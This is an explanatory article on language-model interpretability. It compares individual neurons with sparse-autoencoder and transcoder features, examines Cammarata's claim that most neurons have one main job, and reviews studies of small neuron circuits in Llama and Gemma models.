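Its training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the feature strengths that keeps most of them at zero. The researchers mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight per neuron.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron in the model does anything similar. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it appeared in just one of them. The neuron most closely correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A researcher who studied only neurons would not have found that the model represents Arabic separately.

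To check whether such features are typical, one researcher rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, because many neurons seem to have one clear meaning at their strongest activations but show others at weaker ones. His scores reflected how confident he was in his explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the neuron or feature promotes. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

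The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

Automated tests gave the same result. Anthropic's language model Claude described each feature or neuron from examples, then used the description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features. Claude also judged whether the feature or neuron promotes a given token, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. In GPT-2 XL, a much larger model, only about 1.7% of neurons got a good score in a related test.

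A median of zero is stronger evidence against clear neurons than the low share of universal neurons, because it doesn't depend on whether other models have a similar neuron. But the only rater was one of the paper's authors. The model was also extremely small, with 512 neurons to represent everything useful in a vast collection of text, while GPT2-medium has 192 times as many. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, a model this small should have a lot of it.

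The comparison also favoured features because the researchers had developed their SAE partly by checking whether its features looked interpretable. They also excluded the 460 features, out of 4,096, that were never or almost never active. Nobody had optimised the neurons for clarity. This affects what we can infer from the gap between the scores, but it doesn't improve the neurons' own score.

Bricken and colleagues then trained a second transformer from a different random seed and looked for the same features in it. The Arabic feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91, and the features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a text encoding) had counterparts with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. None of the four corresponded to a single neuron. These matches support the assumption that separately trained models learn the same features, which would mean that universal neurons are lacking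 because features don't have neurons of their own. But the researchers chose these four features because they were easy to analyse, so we can infer little from them about a typical feature.

### Replacing neurons in circuits

Anthropic's later research on circuits builds on learned features for the same reason. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, including Gurnee, wanted to follow the steps by which a model reaches a particular answer. They describe the mismatch between neurons and meaningful concepts as a major obstacle to this, especially in language models.

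Their solution is the cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, while a transcoder imitates the MLP's computation, so it can replace the MLP. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The researchers then trace how the active features affect one another and the predicted token. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token.

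The researchers compared transcoders with the model's own neurons. Since strong activations are usually easier to interpret, they set every neuron below some threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. A higher threshold leaves clearer activations but discards more of the computation. At every threshold, neurons had a substantially worse combination of clarity and accuracy than transcoders. The circuits built from neurons were also worse at a threshold that made the neurons about as interpretable as the features of the smallest transcoders.

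This comparison is useful for anyone who wants a short, readable explanation, but it is weaker evidence about which units the model really uses. Without a threshold, the neurons reproduce the model exactly, because they are part of it. When the best transcoder replaced the MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident. The low accuracy of thresholded neurons shows that weak activations matter collectively. A method that kept the most influential neurons instead of the most active ones might discard less.

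Ameisen and colleagues say that their procedure can still give useful insights with MLP neurons instead of transcoders. Arora and colleagues have since found neuron circuits about as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

The method also misses the neuron functions that researchers understand best. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed where each attention head attends and the number by which each normalisation step divides the stream, so that the effects between features are simple sums. An attention deactivation neuron works by changing the first, and an entropy neuron works mostly by changing the second. Neither effect can appear in a circuit traced this way, whether it is made of neurons or learned features, so the absence of these functions is not evidence that they are rare.

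Circuit tracing has nevertheless spread quickly. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Doubts about learned features

The comparison between neurons and learned features is harder to interpret if an SAE can find clear features in activations that contain little worth explaining. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which destroys everything it has learned, and training an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file". Others fired on apparently arbitrary parts of broader contexts, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They concluded that training gives the model much richer structure than the text alone would produce.

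But SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can also score well on common quality measures. A likely reason is that even random weights preserve information about the current token, and a feature that fires on one word is very easy to describe. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the feature. A feature's effects are better evidence. The Arabic feature raises the probability of Arabic characters, and removing it makes the model's predictions of Arabic text worse, even though the SAE had no information about which tokens its features promote.

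Learned features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to have more specialised features. The researchers often dealt with this by grouping related features by hand, so their circuits partly reflect their judgement about which features belong together.

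A transcoder can also reach the right output through a different computation from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change to the original model and to the substitute model they use for tracing circuits. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. On a deliberately garbled request for malware, the transcoder captured so little of the computation that the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the model itself.

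Finally, SAE dictionaries vary between training runs, even on the same model. If failing to recur counts against neurons as units of explanation, it should count against learned features too. The variation also weakens the argument from universality, that universal neurons are scarce because features are spread over several neurons. They may be scarce partly because there is no single set of features for every model to learn.

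## The case that most neurons have one main job

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, 15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks have one main job. He helped to publish some of the earliest evidence, from an image model, that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. He now argues that he and his colleagues misread that evidence.

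Researchers can study a network's neurons and the connections between them directly if each neuron responds to related things. If neurons combine concepts arbitrarily, researchers have to untangle the network's activations with a second model, such as an SAE, before they can explain much.

### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

The cat-and-car neuron is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others described it as responding to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

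Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says he opened the familiar grid of images, wondered for the first time what one thing they might all show, and saw the answer almost at once.

It is easy to invent a new description that fits the original images, so other images provide better evidence. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shape" predicts the responses to the pool table and the train, which "cats and cars" does not. But these are selected examples, so they don't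 show how well "V shape" predicts the neuron's responses to a random sample of images.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. As Head Topics reports, the revision says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a weaker claim than calling the neuron a V detector. Suppose the neuron's activation averages 10 on cats and cars, 3 on other pointed things and 0 on round ones. The V shape would then explain why cats and cars share a neuron, but "cats and cars" would still better predict when the neuron fires strongly.

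The essay claims that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Describing such a neuron by the objects it responds to produces an odd list. Cammarata instead asks how he would describe the neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a neuron for cars whose output went to several neurons for dogs in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Superposition requires this recovery, because spreading a feature over several neurons is useful only if something later in the network uses the combination. He now says that nothing in InceptionV1 uses this one, and that he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this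 way.

The model's last layer was a stronger counterexample, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

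If he is right, the field's best-known examples no longer support superposition, but other evidence for it remains. Researchers at Anthropic showed that superposition can arise during ordinary training of small artificial networks when the useful features are rare, as the Transformer Circuits Thread summarises. The neuron in Pythia that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" also needs its own explanation, because a shape in an image model doesn't explain it.

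### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those, during training. In his example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

In this chain, "diy" is related to "iy" by spelling, and "do it yourself" is related to "diy" by meaning. But "iy" and "do it yourself" have no direct relation, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only those two would call the neuron polysemantic.

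Cammarata describes superposition and recursive generalization as near opposites:

| | Recursive generalization | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Things related to what the neuron already detects | Unrelated things that rarely occur together |
| Effect of having fewer neurons | Each neuron covers a broader concept | Neurons take on more unrelated concepts |
| What one meaning tells you about the others | They are probably close to it | Almost nothing |

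Training plausibly favors neurons that fire on related things, because a neuron pushes the residual stream along the same line whatever makes it fire. If a neuron raises the probability of words like "project" and "tools", that push is useful after both "diy" and "do it yourself". If it also fired on the names of rivers, it would make those words more likely where they don't fit, and other neurons would have to correct it. A neuron could still fire on unrelated things that are rare enough to do little harm.

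Cammarata and others first described the idea in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), before he had watched any neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He says that even these took on sensible, related meanings as they developed. Watching a neuron during training is more informative than looking at a finished one, because the order in which its meanings appear can show whether one developed from another.

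Another of Cammarata's examples, which thezvi quotes, comes from a much larger language model. A neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on Base64 strings in web addresses. Base64 rewrites text in a different set of characters, so "pro" becomes "cHJv". Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and he found a similar connection when he translated the Bengali.

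The model may well have learned to recognise the same fragment in several encodings, which would make this one job. But the example also shows how hard a researcher may work to find a connection, and almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps. Recursive generalization is therefore testable only if researchers restrict which links count or show that the neuron acquired its meanings in the order the explanation requires.

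The two explanations are also less opposed than the table suggests. Cammarata uses "superposition" to mean packing unrelated things together, but the more common definition also allows related features. A neuron for ten kinds of car could fit that definition if later layers use other neurons to tell the ten apart. Cammarata rejects only the claim that the grouping is arbitrary.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. The claim that most neurons have one main job therefore needs separate evidence.

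### Poles and the audit of Qwen3-32B

The evidence for language models is an audit of Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary.

A pole appears to be one side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The distinction matters because Qwen3-32B, like Llama-3.1-8B, has neurons with two input vectors, called gated neurons:

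activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU is a soft threshold much like GELU. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and never goes below about −0.28. If w_gate · x is 3, the gate is open and SiLU gives about 2.9. The neuron's activation is then about +5.7 if w_up · x is 2, and about −5.7 if w_up · x is −2. Positive and negative activations therefore push the residual stream in exactly opposite directions.

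The audit's figure is a share of poles, not the share of neurons that respond to one thing. A neuron whose positive pole responds to contracts and whose negative pole responds to recipes has one main job at each pole, but as a whole it responds to two unrelated things. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and some of those have a different job at each.

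Cammarata's summary of the audit omits how many poles were sampled and who judged them. With a random sample of 500, the number of neurons he used when he re-examined GPT-2 XL, the margin of error on the 90% figure would be less than three percentage points. The criterion for judging the poles could change the figure by much more than that.

The share of neurons with one main job depends on how far into the weak activations the judge looks, on the neurons' depth in the network, and on what the judge counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. One neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to him. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these weaker responses as offshoots of one job.

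The figure is higher on a looser criterion. Cammarata examined smaller sets more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations. The main audit gives the same figure if we count poles with two related jobs as well as those with one.

The figure also depends on how readily the judge sees connections. Suppose that when a pole has two unrelated jobs, the judge still finds a connection between them 30% of the time and records one job. A reported 90% would then correspond to a true share of about 86%. If the judge found a connection 80% of the time, the true share would be only 50%. Researchers can measure this error by mixing the strongest examples from two random poles, presenting them as if they came from one pole, and counting how often the judge finds a single job. Without this control, we can't tell how much the judge's errors inflate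 the 90%.

For the same reason, and as thezvi points out, the 90% can't be compared directly with the 1.7% that OpenAI's automated descriptions achieved for GPT-2 XL in 2023. Both the model and the test were different.

### Testing descriptions on another model

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable units of computation that can be described concisely. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it doesn't repeat the audit. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check.

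It does ask more of a description than that it sound right. An AI agent investigates each neuron and writes a description, which then faces several tests:

- **Detection.** Can someone who has only the description pick out the texts on which the neuron fires?
- **Simulation.** Can they predict how strongly it fires?
- **Input synthesis.** Does new text written from the description make the neuron fire?
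- **Mode classification.** If the neuron has several distinct uses, or modes, can they tell which one an example belongs to?

These tests catch different mistakes. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for 5% of its strong activations and the description mentioned only Colorado, the description would still do perfectly on input synthesis, because new text about Colorado would make the neuron fire every time. In a detection test on a representative sample, the description would miss 5% of the texts on which the neuron fires. If the test included only the very strongest activations, the description might miss none.

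Shilov and colleagues, who also work with Goodfire, summarise the result as concise descriptions that predict and simulate strong activations. Testing a description by its predictions is better than relying on a judge's impression, because a vague description predicts badly. "Things related to America" would fit the Colorado neuron's examples but would wrongly predict activity on Texas and baseball. However, the result covers only strong activations, and a neuron could have one clear meaning at those levels and several others at weaker ones.

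Tigges and colleagues also examine what a neuron does when it fires. They trace the subcircuits it takes part in (small sets of connected components around it) and infer a computational function from each. They then group similar subcircuits into modes. Some neurons have a single mode, some have one dominant mode, and others have several.

On this view, whether a neuron is clean depends less on whether a person can think of a word that covers all the examples. Texts about two different subjects may activate a neuron through the same subcircuit, in which case they probably belong to the same job. Texts that seem to be about one subject may also activate it through different subcircuits.

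It also allows a neuron to have several meanings that the model can still distinguish. Two of the study's cases trace how the model does this. In general, it can use the other active components. If the Colorado neuron fires alongside neurons for storms and wind speeds, later layers can treat its output differently than if it fires alongside neurons for Denver and skiing. On this view, a neuron can be a usable unit of explanation even if it isn't monosemantic, but its description has to include which other components are active with it.

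The study also uses random directions in activation space as baselines, for the same purpose as the rotated baselines in the search for universal neurons.

Gated neurons complicate the idea of two poles because the same pole can have two different kinds of cause. An activation is positive when both factors are positive or when both are negative. For example, if SiLU gives −0.28 and w_up · x is −5, the activation is +1.4. These double-negative activations are usually weak, but they help restore the model's reasoning after Tigges and colleagues remove activations by strength. An accurate description of a neuron's strong activations can therefore leave out activations that the model's reasoning depends on.

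### Objections

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote Gurnee and colleagues' studies of GPT-2 and Pythia. The International Business Times (2026) reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

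The essay already partly concedes this. Cammarata says the exact proportion depends on what counts as one thing, and that not much in interpretability depends on the answer. He included a number because early readers felt lost without one, but he cares more about why things share a neuron.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still has to judge which meanings count as related. A loose standard would make recursive generalization look common even in a network that assigned meanings to neurons arbitrarily. Records of how neurons develop during training, and the subcircuits in the companion study, are better answers because they depend less on that judgement.

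Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a good description. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

Some of these gaps come from poles that remain unexplained. Suppose 3% of poles are unexplained and a computation uses a hundred poles. On average, three of the hundred will be unexplained, and if the unexplained poles are spread at random, there is only about a 5% chance that the computation uses none of them. Other gaps come from combinations of neurons, and GPT2-medium alone has about 4.8 billion pairs. If a later neuron detects a dangerous combination, a researcher who reads every neuron could find it.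 But if the two outputs simply add up in the residual stream and change the prediction, the combination won't appear in any single neuron's description.

Cammarata expects the problem to get easier as researchers explain more of a network, because each explanation has to fit those around it, as in a crossword. He also raises the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels it highly speculative.

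*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some support to both sides. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic rather than at Goodfire, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Part 2*, they found that neurons chosen by their meanings detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

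Other reactions in October were less specific. thezvi quotes a post by Evžen Wybitul that lists Leo Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine, while several people at OpenAI were treating it as historic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers' approach to safety, responded with a parable, which the International Business Times describes as sharp pushback. thezvi thinks Yudkowsky became only slightly less pessimistic. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, though sympathetic, warns that Cammarata may be wrong about the finding or about what it means.

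Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because its services are worth more if networks are easy to understand. It partners with companies to interpret their models, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. On the other hand, the essay argues against an SAE-based approach that Goodfire itself used in research published in 2024. The commercial interest makes replication by other groups more valuable, particularly of the 90% figure, but it is no reason to dismiss the results.

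### A concept or a function

"One main job" could mean that a neuron detects one concept or that it performs one function in a circuit. Most of Cammarata's examples fit the first meaning. The Trump neuron, the *Titanic* neuron and a neuron for satisfaction at a cheap purchase that outperforms an expensive one are all named after what makes them fire. His correction about the *Titanic* neuron is closer to the second meaning, because it says that some of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations anticipate the word "boat". The subcircuits in the companion study are closer still.

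Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one job if we judge it by this effect, but if we judge it by subject, it responds to both computer security and the Bible. The automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name "John".

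In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is the best independent support for the view that neurons have one main job, provided that "job" means what the neuron adds to the stream. It doesn't confirm the audit's 90% figure, because the audit counts poles and this work counts cases in which a neuron fires, and because the "John" neuron could pass this test but fail one based on its inputs.

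Neither result shows how many neurons have the kinds of circuit function that Gurnee and colleagues identified from GPT-2's weights. They showed that neuron 3594 in layer 4 turns down a particular attention head, but not what makes the neuron fire in ordinary text. We have a good description of what the Trump neuron detects, but that description doesn't show which later components use its output or what they do with it.

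## The case that small groups of neurons are the working units

Other researchers start from groups of neurons instead of individual neurons. They ask which neurons a model needs for a given prediction, and whether it uses the same few neurons for similar predictions. On this view, a neuron can be a useful part of an explanation even if it never performs a whole function alone, and it matters less whether each neuron has one clear meaning.

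This view depends on neuron circuits being small. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, found that they can be about as small as circuits made of learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers had generally assumed that only learned features gave circuits small enough to study. Much of the apparent difference in size came from what earlier researchers had counted as a neuron.

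### Activations and outputs

An MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, whose contributions sum to an output vector of 4,096 numbers. Earlier circuit studies often compared SAE features with those output numbers, whereas Arora and colleagues used the 14,336 neuron activations.

If a neuron in a tiny model has the output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a circuit made of activations can include its whole contribution as one item. Including the same contribution using the layer's output numbers takes all four, and each of them also contains contributions from every other neuron.

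There is also little reason to expect a single output number to mean anything. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would produce completely different output numbers, but the neurons' activations and the model's predictions would stay the same. Researchers call the neurons' axes a privileged basis because the activation function applies to each neuron separately.

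In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of outputs. Results were similar in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

### Scoring each neuron's influence

Testing every possible group of neurons would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues first estimated each neuron's influence. They compared two texts that call for different answers:

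score = (activation on text 1 − activation on text 2) × slope

The slope is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference for "are" over "is", its score is 0.4.

The slope can change between the two activations, so a common method, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several points in between. In this study, that took ten backward passes, each calculating slopes by working back through the network. The estimates can still be noisy in deep models.

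Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, a method that needs one backward pass. When calculating the slope, RelP reduces the model's computation to sums and products by treating three quantities as constants: each head's attention proportions, the number by which each normalisation step divides the stream, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input.

The usual calculation counts credit twice when a gated neuron multiplies two inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but each input gets the full 6 in credit, for a total of 12. RelP halves the credit each input gets, so the total matches the product.

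Like Ameisen and colleagues' circuit tracing, RelP therefore misses neurons that act by switching off an attention head or through the final normalisation. But Arora and colleagues used RelP scores only to choose neurons, and they tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

### About a hundred neurons for verb agreement

The main test used sentence openings where the next word is a verb. The simplest were like "The parents", which takes "are", not "is". Harder ones put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

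They measured D, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To remove a neuron, they replaced its activation with its average over a dataset. The first measure of a circuit is then

faithfulness = [D(circuit only) − D(all neurons averaged)] / [D(full model) − D(all neurons averaged)]

If D is 6 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 5.7 with only the circuit working normally, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others alone. The same fraction, now called completeness, should then be close to 0. It would be higher if neurons outside the circuit could do the same work.

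About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 gave near-perfect results on both measures. A circuit of 200 neurons uses fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons and is comparable in size to the best circuits made of SAE features. The number of different neurons may be lower, because a neuron that appears at two token positions is counted twice.

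The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" is partly interpretable. At "secretaries", one of the most influential neurons is in layer 17 and fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, most of the influential neurons are in the last few layers and relate to the form of the verb. One of them fires before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch. Attention heads have to carry information about "secretaries" to "cars", but a list of neurons doesn't show how they do this.

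This is a narrow behaviour, and the test makes a small circuit easier to find. Removed neurons are held at their average, so they still contribute whatever the sentences in the dataset have in common, and the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. However, setting removed neurons to zero instead did not change the ranking of the methods.

The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. The researchers removed connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and had to keep about 100,000 of them to hold faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram.

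### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Verb agreement doesn't require much reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also examined the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which has an intermediate step. Researchers at Anthropic had traced this question through transcoder features in a different model and found groups of features for each step.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers then picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The groups for Dallas and Texas had two neurons each, and the groups for "capital" and "state" had six each. The other two groups were four neurons that promoted the names of capitals in general and three that promoted "Austin".

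The neurons in a group are often less specific than its label. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "Austin" neurons favours words that end in "un". The group can still identify the answer if Austin is the only thing its neurons have in common.

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. A multiplier of 0 removes a neuron's contribution, and a negative multiplier reverses it. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, labeled "state", did not change the top answer.

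They also tested one neuron from the group that promotes capitals, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions of this kind. For most of the questions, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So a single neuron can sometimes control a step, even though the method was meant to find groups.

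This is good evidence that the labelled neurons affect the answer in the expected way, but weaker evidence that the six groups explain how the model answers, since the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, partly because their descriptions fitted. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Some steps may also have no neuron of their own. The researchers asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found neurons for particular languages, for words such as "hot", and for the scale a word belongs to, such as temperature, but none for "opposite" in general.

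### Searching for groups without choosing a task

The researchers in these experiments chose the task first, but a model might not divide its work into the tasks people think of. Shilov and colleagues therefore ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million passages from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together.

For each text, they scored every neuron by its influence on the model's top prediction:

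score = |activation × slope of the log-probability of the top token|

They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, leaving out the last two because influence there was spread over more neurons. They then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together in these lists.

Raw counts would be misleading, because two neurons that often matter will sometimes matter together by chance. If each of two neurons is on the list for 1% of 10 million texts, chance alone gives about 1,000 joint appearances, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,500 would be about 16 standard deviations above the expected 1,000. The researchers connected two neurons only if their count was at least 8 standard deviations above the expected number.

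This produces a network in which linked neurons matter on the same texts. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, then divided the network into groups, which the paper calls communities. The researchers ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were influential on more than 20% of texts.

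Neurons that matter on the same texts may not be doing anything together, so the groups at this stage were only candidates. The researchers tested them on another 10 million texts by comparing the model's next-token probabilities p with the probabilities q after an intervention:

KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The KL divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token, a KL of 0.2 means that the token's probability has dropped to 82%, and a KL of 0.7 means that it has dropped to about 50%. A group had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

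- **Necessity.** Setting the group's neurons to zero gives a KL of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency.** Setting all the other neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a KL of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity.** Setting all the neurons in those layers to zero, including the group but not the always-on ones, gives a KL of at least 0.7.

Testing whether a group of neurons is sufficient for a prediction is informative only if the model needs the neurons in those layers to make it. If the model could make the same prediction without any of them, every group would appear sufficient.

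### Six neurons after "an"

The best-studied group consists of six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". For the text "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article "an".

The larger group that these six belong to passed all three tests on 20,339 texts, and 99.7% of those ended in "an". That shows the group is specific to this behaviour, but not that the behaviour usually depends on the group. Shilov and colleagues therefore took 8,000 random texts that ended in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them.

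| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove every neuron except the four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

In the last row, ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers nearly reproduce the original prediction. A KL of 0.053 is equivalent to a token's probability falling from 100% to 95%, and a KL of 4.99 is equivalent to it falling from 100% to below 1%.

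Removing six neurons does more damage than removing all but four, possibly because other neurons in these layers support words that fit the meaning, such as "crucial". Removing only the six would leave nothing to suppress those words, while removing nearly all the neurons would also remove the support for them.

The test never removed the four always-on neurons, which complicates the claim that six neurons are enough. The four are probably not specific to "an", because three of them are among 12 that Arora and colleagues excluded from their own circuits for being active in every dataset.

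Some predictions barely depend on the group. After "to give you an", the model predicts "example" almost as well without the group, presumably because it has memorized the whole phrase.

### Redundant voting

To see how each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 texts where the group had passed the tests. They kept the other neurons in the six layers at zero, except for the always-on ones. The table gives the mean KL for some of the combinations, so its figures are not directly comparable with the medians above.

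| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own, but the other five work almost as well without it. The researchers call this redundant voting. All six neurons promote the same outcome, some more strongly than others, and several different combinations are enough to produce it.

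Removing one neuron makes so little difference partly because of the softmax. When several neurons contribute equally to a probability close to 100%, removing one hardly lowers it, as with the four invented neurons that make numbers more likely after "October". Later neurons may also respond more strongly when an earlier one is missing, which would be a form of self-repair.

One group, however, depends heavily on a single neuron. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, copy names from earlier in the text. In an article about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the group leads the model to predict "Delta" again, and without it the model predicts "location". Removing only neuron 6134 in layer 23 raises the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had originally given the right token a probability of 100%, a KL of 7.37 would mean that the token's probability had fallen below 0.1%.

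Removing neurons one at a time would therefore reveal this copying neuron but none of the six for "an". The group is a better unit than the neuron for explaining what happens after "an". Copying may be better described as one essential neuron with six supporting neurons, although the result doesn't show that the essential neuron would be enough on its own.

### How much of the model the groups cover

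Shilov and colleagues counted a text as explained if some group passed all three tests on it in at least one layer. By this standard, the groups explained 10.3% of the texts that the researchers had not used to find them. The figure drops to 8.7% if the same group has to pass in a set of at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it has to pass in a set of at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of texts.

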